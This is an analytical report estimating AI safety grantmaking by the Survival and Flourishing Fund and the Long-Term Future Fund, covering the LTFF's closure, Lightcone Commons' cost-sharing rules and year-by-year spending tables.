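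Parikh's reasons did not include a lack of money. Other funders had begun making many grants for technical research, career changes and policy, and several were asking how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. Parikh doubted that the field's greatest need was more hours of evaluation. He thought it was more important to notice neglected considerations early and act on them, and that full-time grantmakers were badly placed to do so because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. The LTFF had been designed around part-time managers for this reason, but those managers now had other work that seemed more valuable to them.

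The third reason was that the fund's more unusual grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal and reputational risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which housed the fund. Parikh found himself limiting the grants he would consider to those CEA could handle. He called this a reasonable trade for CEA to make, though not one he wanted to make himself. The LTFF's grant list is therefore an imperfect guide to what its managers thought best, since some projects they liked may never have reached a vote.

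EA Funds drew the opposite lesson about staffing. It credits the recent success of its Animal Welfare Fund mainly to a full-time head who hired a strong team, and it has built the LTFF's successor on that model. The two views are partly compatible, because a full-time team can answer a student's application quickly without having deep views on alignment research. But they conflict over who should judge speculative projects, and neither side has offered evidence beyond its own experience.

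Parikh argued against keeping the fund's name under new managers, on the grounds that its track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular managers and that donors had given because they trusted them. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) takes a similar view. The organization, which recommends charities and funds to donors, had relied on the LTFF since 2023, but it declined to apply its assessment of the LTFF to a fund with a new team and a different scope.

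### The remaining $3.7 million

The LTFF closed with about $3.7 million unspent, roughly a year of grants at the middle estimate above. Unlike in 2023, money was apparently not the main limit on grantmaking, although some of the balance may have arrived recently or been set aside for grants awaiting payment.

The closing announcement gives two different descriptions of how this money is to be divided. In one, the whole balance moves to the new fund, whose name is left as a placeholder. The LTFF managers then oversee the spending of "up to" three-quarters of it, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest is for the new fund's own first grants. In the other, the managers spend three-quarters (about $2.8 million) on existing applications and on projects aimed at the long-term future, and give the remaining quarter (about $0.9 million) to the new fund as a seed grant.

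The recipients are much the same either way, but the accounts would differ. If the whole balance moved first, the new fund would record $3.7 million of income, and its name might appear on grants that the LTFF's managers had chosen. With a seed grant, it would record only $0.9 million. The seed grant is probably the real plan, because that version includes dollar amounts and is consistent with the later parts of the announcement, and the leftover placeholder suggests that the first passage was an early draft. EA Funds also gives the seed grant as about $1 million.

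The balance may have grown a little since then. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* states that the fund no longer takes applications or donations, but Giving What We Can planned to keep sending it a share of the money its Risks and Resilience Fund received before October 2026. Giving What We Can expected the LTFF's managers to allocate the remaining balance in a final round late that year.

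### Lightcone Commons

Habryka, who also heads Lightcone Infrastructure, launched Lightcone Commons in the summer of 2026 so that several funders could use a version of the S-Process to choose grants together. His announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, lists about $2 million from the LTFF among the tentative commitments for the first round. If the LTFF contributed that amount, about $0.8 million of the $2.8 million was left for its ordinary process.

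Each evaluator on the platform submits a funding order, a ranking of where money should go first and at what point the next project becomes equally good. Funders can rank projects too, or they can rank evaluators and let them decide. When several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets:

funder's share = shared cost × funder's budget ÷ combined budgets of the funders sharing it.

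Suppose that the LTFF has $2 million in the round and Tallinn has $10 million, and both want a laboratory to receive up to $120,000 in total. The LTFF pays $20,000 and Tallinn pays $100,000. If the LTFF wanted the laboratory to receive up to $150,000, it would pay the last $30,000 alone, bringing its share to $50,000. The laboratory would probably think of this as one grant, but a correct record of the LTFF's spending must include only the LTFF's share.

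The LTFF's spending is also easy to confuse with its managers' choices, because managers can choose grants for other funders. Habryka and Parikh both signed up as evaluators, and any funder could defer to them. If Moskovitz let Parikh allocate $1 million, the grants would reflect the judgment of the LTFF's former head, but the money would still be Moskovitz's.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The tentative commitments totaled about $24.3 million: $10 million from Tallinn, about $5 million from Moskovitz, at least $5 million from two anonymous donors, about $2 million each from the LTFF and ARM Fund, and $0.3 million from two smaller donors. Tallinn's money depended on others giving $10 million, and their commitments met that condition even without the LTFF. Every funder could still change its amount or withdraw.

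Funders normally pay fees of 5% on top of their grants, 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators. Lightcone waived both fees for the LTFF because Habryka would otherwise have been on both sides of the transaction. The waiver saved the LTFF about $100,000 on $2 million. One reader of the closing announcement approved but pointed out that the larger conflict remained, since in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought such conflicts acceptable as long as everyone recognised them.

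#### The first round's results

Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, and Habryka aimed to announce recommendations by about 23 October. By mid-November Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and posted a report on them.

The LTFF supplied only about 8% of the round's tentative commitments, so the round's total does not measure the LTFF's spending. Estimating that spending requires the LTFF's individual share, which the platform does not require anyone to publish. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, funders can choose to make their grants public, and evaluators can choose to publish their rankings and how much of each recommendation the round filled. A grant list sorted by evaluator would not show which dollars came from the LTFF. Without a breakdown by funder, the planned $2 million is the best available figure.

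Here too, the amount allocated can differ from the amount paid, though the gap should be smaller than in SFF's 2025 round. Funders promise to send the money within two months of finalizing their amounts, and the platform bars any who don't. Recommendations are due in late October, so payments could run to the end of December, and a report from mid-November could show at most part of them. Habryka also dropped SFF's special treatment of matching pledges and expected few applicants to ask for one, so recipients should rarely need to raise outside money before collecting their grants.

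The platform's channel for faster grants could cause double counting. A funder can give a trusted person a budget for immediate grants, which work much like SFF's Speculation Grants. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates $50,000 to it, the first $10,000 goes back into the person's budget and the project receives another $40,000. Adding the early grant to the round's allocation would give a total of $60,000 for a project that received $50,000. Habryka planned to limit such grants in the first round, so the error should be small for 2026 but could grow later.

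### The Transformative AI Fund

The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, began with a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and Parikh as an adviser. Like the LTFF, it takes applications at any time from individuals and new projects. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants are usually $10,000 to $150,000, and few exceed $300,000. Unlike the LTFF, the new fund supports work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where they overlap with AI. It also accepts projects on the moral status of digital minds and on what a good future with AI would look like, but expects these to be a small minority of its grants.

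EA Funds promised better reporting than the LTFF provided in its last two years. It planned to publish reports, quarterly at first, that break down grants by cause and size and explain representative ones. As of early December 2026, the first was due before the end of the year. The existing database will include only public grants, but the totals in the reports will also count private ones, so the reports should give a more complete yearly figure.

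If EA Funds keeps to this plan, the record from late 2026 will be better than the record for the two years before it. Giving What We Can intends to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, which gives EA Funds another reason to publish on time. The gap between March 2024 and August 2026 will remain unless the LTFF's managers publish totals for that period like those in earlier payout reports.

The LTFF's series can run to the end of 2026 if the final $3.7 million is listed on a separate line. Adding it to the middle estimate of $2.2 million for January to August would give $5.9 million, the fund's highest yearly figure since 2023, but most of that would come from the fund emptying its account. Any grants the managers pay after December belong to 2027. The Transformative AI Fund's grants should start a new series because its team, scope and reporting rules differ from the LTFF's.

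## How much of the money went to AI safety

Both funds' totals include money for causes other than AI safety. In 2025 SFF recommended $1.5 million for a system that screens orders of synthetic DNA, and in March 2024 the LTFF awarded $140,000 to a coordinator of rationality meetups. How much of each total went to AI safety depends on how one defines AI safety and classifies organizations that work on several causes.

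*An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey of the field's funders last updated in January 2025, counts work on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks. It leaves out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. One commenter wanted "AI safety" to mean only a branch of technical research plus the training, outreach and grantmaking that support it, with policy research and activism under a separate heading, "AI risk mitigation". That would noticeably lower the totals, since the AI Policy Institute, GovAI and six similar policy groups account for $5.3 million, or 15% of the money, in SFF's 2025 round. Most people who sort these grants include policy work, and so do the counts below.

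### SFF's 2025 round

An analyst outside SFF looked at the websites of the organizations recommended in 2025 (89 by the analyst's count) and assigned each organization one or two causes. They considered only the last two years of each organization's work, because many earlier grantees had since moved into AI. The minimum estimate for a cause counts only money for organizations that clearly work mainly on it. The maximum adds the full amount for every organization that has it as one of two causes. The best guess is the average of the minimum and maximum.

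| Cause | Minimum | Best guess | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.17M | $29.40M | $30.62M |
| Biosecurity | $2.25M | $2.57M | $2.88M |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.03M | $0.16M | $0.29M |
| Various | $1.32M | $2.11M | $2.89M |

On these figures, AI received 82% to 89% of the $34.33 million recommended, with a best guess of 86%.

Averaging the minimum and maximum has the same effect as splitting every mixed grant in half. For example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on both AI and biosecurity, was recommended $565,000. That money counts toward the maximum for both fields but the minimum for neither, so each field's best guess includes half of it, $282,500. If the think tank actually spent 80% of its budget on AI, the right figure for AI would be $452,000, and the best guess would be too low by about $170,000, or half a percent of the round.

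The rule introduces little error here because the analyst treated only $2.46 million as mixed. The gap between the minimum and maximum for AI equals the other three gaps combined, so all of that money was shared between AI and one other cause. The best guesses add up to $103,000 less than SFF's total. That is exactly the amount recommended for Forethought Research, which studies the transition to advanced AI, so the recommendation may have been left out by accident.

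The analyst did not publish each organization's label, but the totals are precise enough to work out how some of the large, debatable grants were classified, including four that can be used to test the method.

SecureDNA, the DNA screening project, is counted entirely as biosecurity because screening would be worth funding even if AI did not exist. Its $1,500,000 and the $754,000 for SecureBio, the biosecurity group that receives SecureDNA's money, make up the whole biosecurity minimum. Screening could also be considered an AI safeguard, because AI may make it easier to design a dangerous virus and a supplier that screens orders would still refuse to make the DNA. Counting SecureDNA as AI safety would raise the best guess from 86% to 90%.

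Ovelle Bio, a fertility company, was recommended $667,000. The analyst can't have counted this grant in the biosecurity minimum, because the other two grants account for all of it, and the grant is larger than the $625,000 shared between AI and biosecurity. The analyst lists fertility among the "various" causes, so the grant is presumably counted there. That seems right, and classifying it as biosecurity because of the company's name would have overstated biosecurity by 30%. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, at least two Recommenders publicly disendorsed this grant.

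The forecasting platform Metaculus ($750,000) and Lightcone Infrastructure ($1,311,000) are harder to classify. Neither fits in the "various" minimum once Ovelle is included, and together they come to $2.06 million, more than the $1.57 million shared between AI and "various". The analyst must therefore have counted at least one of them wholly as AI, probably Lightcone, since forecasting is on the analyst's list of other causes.

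Lightcone's site LessWrong hosts a great deal of writing on both AI alignment and other subjects. Treating Lightcone as mixed would lower the best guess for AI to $28.7 million, or 84%. Leaving out both Lightcone and Metaculus would lower it to about 81%. The analyst expected that corrections would not move any cause by more than a few percent, which is fairly accurate for these four cases.

### Sorting the 2024 round again

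A spreadsheet for SFF's 2024 round, probably by the same analyst, has a column of guessed topics. It labels $14.99 million of the $21.06 million as AI, $0.59 million as biosecurity and $2.74 million as other causes. The labels are much less complete than those for 2025. Of the 89 rows, 28 have no topic or only a question mark, and even MIRI's has no topic.

The spreadsheet's total is also $1.2 million above the $19.86 million that SFF expected to distribute. Ten of its recipients, listed at a total of $1.88 million, are not in SFF's later list, and it omits Lightcone, which is in SFF's list. The analyst probably worked from an earlier version of that list. Without the ten recipients' grants that the spreadsheet labels as AI, its AI total falls to about $13.4 million.

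The labels also have problems. The rows labeled only "AI" add up to $12.97 million, so the $14.99 million must include about $2 million in grants to recipients with mixed or doubtful labels. One $520,000 row lists "Players Philanthropy Fund" under "Other", but the version published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund shows that the money is for the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI. Players Philanthropy Fund is the fellowship's fiscal sponsor.

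Starting again from SFF's own list is safer. The table below does this for 2024 and applies the same rules to 2025, using recommended amounts. "Clearly AI" covers technical research, policy, training and journalism about AI. The fairness row contains recipients that only the Fairness Track recommended. The mixed row includes organizations with several causes and those whose work is unclear from their names and entries.

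| Group | 2024 | Share | 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly AI | $11.00M | 58% | $22.50M | 66% |
| Fairness Track only | $1.45M | 8% | $0.51M | 1% |
| Mixed or unclear | $5.47M | 29% | $8.00M | 23% |
| Not AI | $1.09M | 6% | $3.33M | 10% |
| Total recommended | $19.01M | | $34.33M | |

For 2024 the AI share is therefore between 58% and 94%, depending on whether the two middle rows count in full or not at all. For 2025 it is between 66% and 90%.

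These ranges are wide because the mixed row is large. In 2024 it includes $1,083,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, $522,000 for the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy and $518,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on technology policy. Splitting every mixed grant in half could make the estimate wrong by up to $2.7 million in either direction, or 14% of the round. The analyst's 2025 range was narrower mainly because the analyst put organizations like these wholly under AI. There is good reason to do that after reading an organization's website, but not when working only from SFF's list.

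Splitting the mixed row in half and leaving out the fairness row puts AI safety's share at 72% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. Including the fairness row makes it 80% and 79%. There is little sign of a large shift between the two years. The analyst's own figures appear to show one, from 71% to 86%, but much of that rise comes from more careful labelling.

The analyst also had the impression that SFF used to spread its money more widely, with more for nuclear risk, disaster resilience and research into which causes matter most. That may well be true of the earlier rounds, but the share that clearly went to causes other than AI rose between 2024 and 2025, mainly because SecureDNA's recommendation grew from $128,000 to $1.5 million.

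Labels based on an organization's recent work can also be wrong for its earlier grants. If a group moved from nuclear policy to AI in 2024, it belongs under AI in the 2025 round, but applying that label to its 2021 grant would overstate how much of SFF's early giving went to AI.

### General support and the Fairness Track

The stated purpose of each of SFF's 88 entries in 2025 begins with "General support", and a recipient can spend such a grant on anything within its mission. Sorting these grants therefore means sorting organizations, and a grant made because of one team may pay for another. Entries that name a team are more informative. In 2024 SFF recommended $99,000 for the whole of Rethink Priorities, a research group that works on many causes. In 2025 it had separate entries of $28,000 for the group's AI strategy team and $166,000 for a team that compares moral and empirical worldviews,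 so a reader can at least see that most of that year's money was not for AI strategy.

An outsider can learn almost nothing about the funded work from some entries. For example, Medronho was recommended $564,000 in 2025, or 1.6% of the round, for "General support of Medronho", with a fiscal sponsor as the receiving charity.

Even when a recipient is described perfectly, readers can disagree about which cause the grant supports. For example, much of the work that the Fairness Track supports is AI safety under a definition that covers any serious harm from AI, but not under the narrower one in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

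In 2024, seven recipients received support only from the Fairness Track. The largest recommendation was $365,000 for Emma Pierson's group at the University of California, Berkeley. Others included $326,000 for an AI governance laboratory at Brown University and $258,000 for JUSTICE, a British law reform charity. The Brown laboratory would fit most definitions of AI safety that include policy. JUSTICE would fit few of them, though its grant may have been partly for work on AI.

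Subtracting everything the Fairness Track recommended would be a mistake, because some of it was for AI safety organizations. In 2025 its Recommenders recommended $318,000 for GovAI and $170,000 for FAR AI, both among the better-known ones. Together the two amounts are 27% of the track's $1.8 million. Only three recipients depended on the track alone that year: the AI & Democracy Foundation, a laboratory for responsible AI at Cornell University, and a cybersecurity collaboration at Berkeley.

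Sorting by the track that applicants chose would be worse still. In 2025, applications that targeted fairness, alone or together with freedom, received recommendations totaling $14.31 million. Removing them would cut 42% of the round's total, almost eight times the amount that the Fairness Track's Recommenders put forward.

### The LTFF's move towards AI

The LTFF's records are easier to sort because most entries describe a specific project. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues listed 129 grants worth $4.99 million for May 2023 to March 2024, including the eleven from April 2024. Sorting them by stated purpose gives these totals:

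| Stated purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $4.37M | 88% |
| Biosecurity | $0.17M | 3% |
| Other | $0.33M | 7% |
| Unclear | $0.12M | 2% |

The AI grants range from $500 for a student's laptop to $275,000 for an interpretability platform. Most are for technical research or training for it. Only eleven are plainly for AI policy or governance, and they total about $205,000, less than 5% of the AI money.

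More than three-quarters of the biosecurity money was one anonymous stipend of $127,000, awarded in April 2024. The rest, less than $40,000, went mainly to small travel and training grants, such as $1,702 to attend a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention.

Two grants make up two-thirds of the "other" row: the $140,000 for rationality meetups and $80,000 for Logan Strohl to develop a method of investigation for "the art of rationality". Strohl's description mentions AI alignment as a problem that might benefit. Counting the grant as AI on that basis would raise the AI share to 89%. Strohl's grant is not very different from the $90,000 for experiments on collective human intelligence, which the table counts as AI because the experiments' stated aim was to speed up work on alignment.

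Another $530,000 went to 13 grants without a public report, so people outside the fund can't tell whether it was for AI. The AI share of the total was between 79%, if none of the unreported or unclear grants were for AI, and 91%, if all of them were.

Earlier lists were more varied. The April 2019 round included the biosecurity summit and the Harry Potter novels, the May 2021 report included the pandemic app, and the forecasting tournament received about a fifth of the money in July 2021. No single grant outside AI received close to that share in the 2023–24 list.

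Rough figures suggest that AI safety's share of LTFF spending has grown. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the fund's spending since 2017 at about $20 million, including about $10 million for AI safety. It puts 2023 spending at $6.67 million, including $4.3 million for AI safety. If the larger totals run to the end of 2023, AI safety received about 43% of the money before 2023 and 64% in that year. A later table by the same author lists $4 million of $5.4 million for 2024, or 74%.

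These figures are uncertain. The payout reports imply payments of about $25 million by the end of 2023, so the $20 million may be an older number. The $5.4 million for 2024 is close to the $5.36 million that the fund paid from May 2023 to March 2024, so it may not cover the calendar year. The overview also estimates the 2023 share as "about 2/3" without explaining how it counted training grants or borderline projects. Counting these differently probably explains part of the gap with the 88% above, since the two periods overlap by eight months. The upward trend is more believable than the exact percentages.

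ARM Fund's *Grants* is a partial check on what the managers themselves counted as AI safety. When they launched ARM Fund in December 2023, they listed twelve AI grants that they had recommended at the LTFF, worth $1.35 million. Five grants, worth 41% of the money, were for technical research, three were for what they called building research capacity (including $300,000 for an alignment training programme), and four were for policy. Their definition was broad enough to include surveys of public opinion on AI governance and a student's research visit.

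The list can't show what share of the LTFF's money went to AI because it leaves out everything else the fund supported. It also looks like a selection of the more impressive grants. The listed grants average $112,000, about three times the fund's usual grant, and 21% of the money was for policy, compared with less than 5% in the full list for 2023–24.

No comparable list exists for the fund's last two years, though someone could compile one from the purposes in the grant database. Until then, 88% is a reasonable assumption for the AI share. *Closing the LTFF* says that the Transformative AI Fund, which supports biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI, has "a large overlap in scope" with the LTFF. This suggests that the LTFF had not gone back to spending heavily on other causes.

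### Shares by fund and year

For SFF's earlier rounds, the overview is again the main source. It credits SFF with about $53 million for AI safety since 2019, including about $30 million in 2023. It seems to predate the 2024 grants. If so, about $23 million went to AI safety from 2019 through 2022, or 51% of the $44.9 million announced in those years.

The 2023 share depends on the denominator. The overview's SFF figure of $30 million includes Lightspeed Grants, so the natural comparison is with the announced $42.29 million, which gives 71%. If the figure instead came from SFF's grant table, which omits most of the Lightspeed grants, it would be 96% of the amount listed for that year. That is implausibly high for a fund with SFF's range of interests, so 71% is the better guess.

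| Fund and period | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF, 2019–2022 | – | 51% | – |
| SFF, 2023 | – | 71% | 96% |
| SFF, 2024 main round | 58% | 72%–80% | 94% |
| SFF, 2025 | 66% | 77%–86% | 90% |
| LTFF, 2017–2022 | – | 43% | – |
| LTFF, May 2023 to March 2024 | 79% | 88% | 91% |

A dash means the sources give no basis for a figure. The middle range for 2024 depends on whether the fairness grants count as AI safety. For 2025, the lower end of the range splits the mixed row evenly, and the upper end uses the analyst's best guess from recipients' websites. The upper end deserves somewhat more weight because the analyst had more information about each recipient.

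The overview's 2024 row covers less than half of SFF's money for that year. It lists $13.2 million for AI safety, which is within the range for the main round, but it gives that round's $19.86 million as SFF's total for all grants. The flexHEGs round, which SFF announced separately, adds $4.1 million, all for AI. The Initiative Committee accounts for another $16.61 million, which nobody seems to have sorted by cause. Its recipients include the foundation behind Signal as well as AI groups. If the committee's AI share was about the same as the main round's, SFF recommended between $30 million and $33 million for AI safety in 2024, more than twice the overview's figure.

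### The theme rounds of 2026

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that most grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) go to reducing existential risk from AI. That is probably still true in 2026, but SFF's total for the year will be a worse guide to AI spending than before, because three of its four rounds are mainly about other causes. SFF set aside $2 million to $4 million each for climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. These three themes made up 30% of the planned budget and were meant to fund work that might not have found support in earlier rounds.

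SFF connects each theme to AI. It argues that AI could speed up the spread of clean energy but also increase demand for electricity, and that how people treat animals now may shape how AI systems later treat sentient beings. It also argues that human enhancement would help people keep pace with AI by making them more intelligent.

Applicants did not need to share that interest. The climate round was open to carbon capture, farming methods and ecosystem restoration, and the animal welfare round was open to alternative proteins and campaigns for new laws. The enhancement round has perhaps the closest link to AI risk, since SFF presents it as a response to the possibility that AI replaces humanity. But it funds research on enhancing people and on how they should use the results, which few estimators would call AI safety.

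If 80% of the $63.64 million Main Round went to AI safety and none of the theme money did, the AI share of the year's total would be 73% with theme rounds of $6 million, or 67% with theme rounds of $12 million. Applying 80% to the combined total would therefore overstate AI spending by roughly $5 million to $10 million.

The 80% is a guess, because nobody appears to have sorted the grants in the 2026 Main Round. The full range for 2025 would imply $42 million to $57 million for AI. Nearly half of the money came from Moskovitz, whose preferences may differ from Tallinn's, so the 2025 mix is a weaker guide than it would be with a single donor.

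The themes may also change what ends up in the Main Round. A Speculator could move an application to a theme round even if the applicant had not asked for that. Ovelle Bio and the Vitalism Charity Project, a longevity group, were recommended $887,000 between them in 2025. Similar projects might now apply under human enhancement, which would slightly raise the Main Round's AI share. Compassion in Machine Learning, which was recommended $83,000 in 2025 and tries to make AI models more compassionate, could fit under animal welfare instead. Some AI work may therefore be in the theme rounds, so an estimator will have to read those lists too.

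## A yearly total for the two funds

Adding the amounts that SFF and the LTFF reported for 2021 gives $24.1 million. The amount that reached AI safety projects that year was probably about $10 million. Most of the difference is money for other causes. The rest is money that both funds recorded, and money that SFF recommended in 2021 but probably paid in 2022. For any year, the calculation is

AI safety total = (SFF payments − SFF grants to the LTFF) × SFF's AI share + LTFF payments × the LTFF's AI share.

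Neither fund publishes its payments by calendar year, so the first job is to estimate them.

### LTFF payments by calendar year

Up to 2021, the LTFF's reports fit calendar years fairly well. The fund paid out $1.76 million over three rounds in 2019, and EA Funds reports $1.4 million for all of 2020. The grants in its three reports for 2021 total $4.71 million, within the $3 million to $8 million the managers had expected to spend that year.

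The next two reports cover sixteen and eleven months. The simplest way to convert them is to assume that the fund paid the same amount every month:

2022 = $12.16M × 12/16 = $9.12M

2023 = $12.16M × 4/16 + $5.36M × 8/11 = $3.04M + $3.90M = $6.94M

The remaining $1.46 million belongs to the first three months of 2024.

The assumption of even spreading is weak because the fund's standards and income both changed during these periods. Bergal and colleagues raised the funding threshold at the end of 2022, and estimated that the new one would have ruled out 28% of their earlier grants from that year. But applications rose from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. If the applicants were as good as before and asked for similar amounts, the monthly rate would have fallen by only about 6% (0.72 × 1.30 = 0.94).

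Two other figures suggest larger errors, in opposite directions. The fund spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023, but spreading the total evenly assigns only $760,000 each to March and April. Using the higher rate for those two months lowers the 2022 figure to $8.7 million. However, in the comments on a 2023 EA Funds announcement, a staff member put the LTFF's 2022 grants at about $10 million. If the fund had paid $10 million in 2022 and $1 million in each of March and April 2023, only $160,000 would be left for January and February 2023. The $10 million may be a loose rounding, or it may count recommended money. A range of $8.7 million to $10 million covers both possibilities.

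The later period is probably more uneven. Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold several times in 2023 because the fund was short of cash, and the threshold peaked around September. The managers lowered it after donations recovered. The fund therefore probably paid less in the autumn than in early 2024, so spreading the money evenly across the months would put too much of it in 2023. If the fund paid $1 million in May 2023, and its monthly rate from January to March 2024 was twice the rate from June to December 2023, the 2023 total would be $6.4 million instead of $6.9 million. With the uncertainty about early 2023 included, the total was probably between $6.1 million and $7.5 million.

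The grant database could replace most of this guesswork. Its quarterly dates are precise enough for a yearly total, because no quarter crosses the end of a year. An analyst could add up the four quarters of 2023 and adjust the sum for private and unpaid grants. If the dates mark approval rather than transfer, they would be off by a few weeks, which would affect the total only for grants made around New Year.

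For 2024 and 2025, the best available figures are the $4.2 million and $3.6 million calculated from the fund's lifetime total. These figures also assume that spending was even, but they do so over a longer period and with less evidence.

### SFF payments by calendar year

SFF's figures need a larger adjustment because it usually announces a big round late in the year. It ran its 2024 main round in the second half of the year and planned to announce its 2026 recommendations throughout the fall. Given SFF's usual processing times, a grant it announces in early November could arrive in early December or the following March.

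Some of the money arrives before the announcement, as Speculation Grants. For the second round of 2023, the early grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including Tallinn's $1 million for the group at MIT, add up to $4.70 million, or 22% of the $21.29 million total. The share was 24% in the 2024 main round and 19% in 2025. About four-fifths of a typical late round is thus still unpaid on the day SFF announces it. If half of that goes out before New Year, 40% of the round's money moves into the next year:

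SFF payments in a year = the year's rounds − 40% of its late rounds + 40% of the previous year's late rounds.

The half is a guess based on SFF's stated processing times. The calculation also assumes that SFF paid grants from first-half rounds in the same year, and that the Initiative Committee's $16.61 million for 2024 was paid in 2024.

The late rounds of 2024 are the main round and the flexHEGs round, which total $23.96 million. 40% of that, or $9.6 million, moves out of 2024, and about $8.2 million moves in from the second round of 2023, after removing SFF's grant to the LTFF. The year's total therefore falls only from $40.6 million to $39.2 million.

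This cancellation happens whenever two consecutive late rounds are similar in size, so a mistake about how quickly SFF pays has little effect on the 2024 figure. It matters much more for 2023, because the late round that year was twice as large as the one before. The 2023 figure would be $41.5 million if SFF had paid everything before New Year in both years, and $33.1 million if it had paid nothing between the announcements and January.

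The 2025 round needs separate treatment because of its matching pledges. Recipients had already received $6.74 million when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced the results, and counting half of the $18.47 million in pending ordinary grants adds $9.24 million. The matching payments came later, so the round accounts for about $16.0 million of payments in 2025, less than half of the $34.92 million SFF expected it to distribute. Another $9.6 million from the 2024 rounds brings SFF's payments for the year to $25.6 million.

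### SFF grants to the LTFF

SFF's table lists three grants to the LTFF: $675,000 in the first round of 2021, $1,417,000 in the second round of 2021, and $692,000 in the second round of 2023. When the LTFF spent this money, it listed the same dollars in its own payout reports.

The series removes these grants from SFF's total and keeps the LTFF's payments. This dates the money by when it reached a project and allows the LTFF's AI share to be applied to it. Removing the LTFF's payments instead would require knowing which of its grants SFF had paid for, which is impossible because the LTFF mixes its donations.

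For 2023, the series starts from SFF's announced total. That total includes both Lightspeed tranches, so the series subtracts the full $761,659 rather than the $692,000 in the grant table.

Bergal and colleagues confirm that the $675,000 arrived. The other two are less certain, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) included its usual warning that some grants might not happen. Subtracting them is correct either way, because the LTFF's own spending already includes the money if it arrived, and SFF's total is too high by the same amount if it didn't.

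The LTFF's $200,000 grant to David Krueger's laboratory creates a less visible overlap, because SFF money was to repay up to $120,000 of it. SFF then recommended $1,000,000 for his group, more than enough for the full repayment. The two listed grants add up to $1.2 million, but the funds should have spent only $1.08 million between them, unless SFF had already deducted the repayment from the amount it listed.

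In the same round, SFF recommended $388,000 for Expii, a company founded by Po-Shen Loh. Loh's pandemic app was the other project for which the LTFF expected repayment, of up to $100,000. SFF may have been the source of that repayment too, but the link is too uncertain to justify a deduction.

The full calculation for 2021 looks like this:

| Step | Change | Total for both funds |
|---|---|---|
| SFF's announced rounds plus the LTFF's reports | | $24.07M |
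| Remove SFF's two grants to the LTFF | −$2.09M | $21.98M |
| Remove the repayment for Krueger's laboratory | −$0.12M | $21.86M |
| Move late SFF payments into the next year | −$1.83M | $20.03M |
| Keep only the AI share | −$9.8M | $10.2M |

Adding the two funds' totals for 2021 overstates their combined giving by $2.2 million, or 10%. The error is unusually large that year because SFF's recommendations for the LTFF equaled 44% of everything the LTFF paid out. In most other years, no correction is needed.

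### The combined series

The AI shares are the least certain part of the calculation, especially for the early years. The earlier estimate of 51% for SFF from 2019 through 2022 had no range. Under the rules used for 2024 and 2025, SFF's 2021 recommendations, excluding the LTFF, included $5.1 million that was clearly for AI, $9.0 million that was mixed or unclear, and $3.1 million for other causes. The mixed group includes LessWrong, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The AI share in 2021 was between 30% and 82%, or 56% if half the mixed money is counted as AI. This is close enough to 51% to keep the earlier estimate, with a range of 30% to 82%.

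For the LTFF, 43% looks too low. Fifteen of the 27 grants in EA Funds' May 2021 list were plainly for work on AI, and they account for $1.03 million of the $1.65 million total, or 62%. The series uses 52% for the years through 2022, halfway between 43% and 62%. Because the fund was moving towards AI, the upper limit for 2022 is 88%, the share in its 2023–24 list.

| Year | SFF's AI share | Range | LTFF's AI share | Range |
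|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | 51% | 30%–82% | 52% | 43%–62% |
| 2022 | 51% | 30%–82% | 52% | 43%–88% |
| 2023 | 71% | 58%–94% | 76% | 64%–91% |
| 2024 | 76% | 58%–94% | 88% | 79%–91% |
| 2025 | 82% | 66%–90% | 88% | 79%–91% |
| 2026 | 80% | 66%–90% | 88% | 79%–91% |

SFF's range for 2023 comes from the 2024 round because nobody seems to have sorted the 2023 grants one by one. The LTFF's 76% for that year is halfway between a published estimate of 64% and the 88% in its own list.

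Applying these shares gives the yearly series, in millions of dollars:

| Year | SFF payments | LTFF payments | Both funds | For AI safety | Range for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 2 | 1–3 |
| 2020 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 3 | 2–5 |
| 2021 | 15.4 | 4.6 | 20.0 | 10 | 6–17 |
| 2022 | 17.3 | 9.1 | 26.4 | 14 | 9–24 |
| 2023 | 37.3 | 6.9 | 44.2 | 32 | 23–46 |
| 2024 | 39.2 | 4.2 | 43.4 | 33 | 25–43 |
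| 2025 | 25.6 | 3.6 | 29.2 | 24 | 19–28 |
| 2026, provisional | 47.7 | 2.2 | 49.9 | 40 | 22–61 |

The SFF column leaves out SFF's grants to the LTFF and includes the $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, spread over 2023 and 2024. An estimate that lists Lightspeed separately should subtract that money from the SFF column.

The low end of each range combines the lowest plausible payments with the lowest AI shares, and the high end combines the highest of both. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, because the errors would all have to be in the same direction. The ranges also assume that SFF paid at about the same speed from year to year. If it paid unusually quickly in 2024 and slowly in 2025, the true 2025 figure could be below its range.

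Recipients probably got less money from the two funds in 2025 than in 2024, but the fall does not mean that SFF's Funder had lost interest. AI safety's share of SFF's 2025 round and of the LTFF's grants comes to about $32 million when counted by year of recommendation. Much of the rest of the fall comes from the Initiative Committee, which has $16.61 million of listed grants for 2024 and none for 2025.

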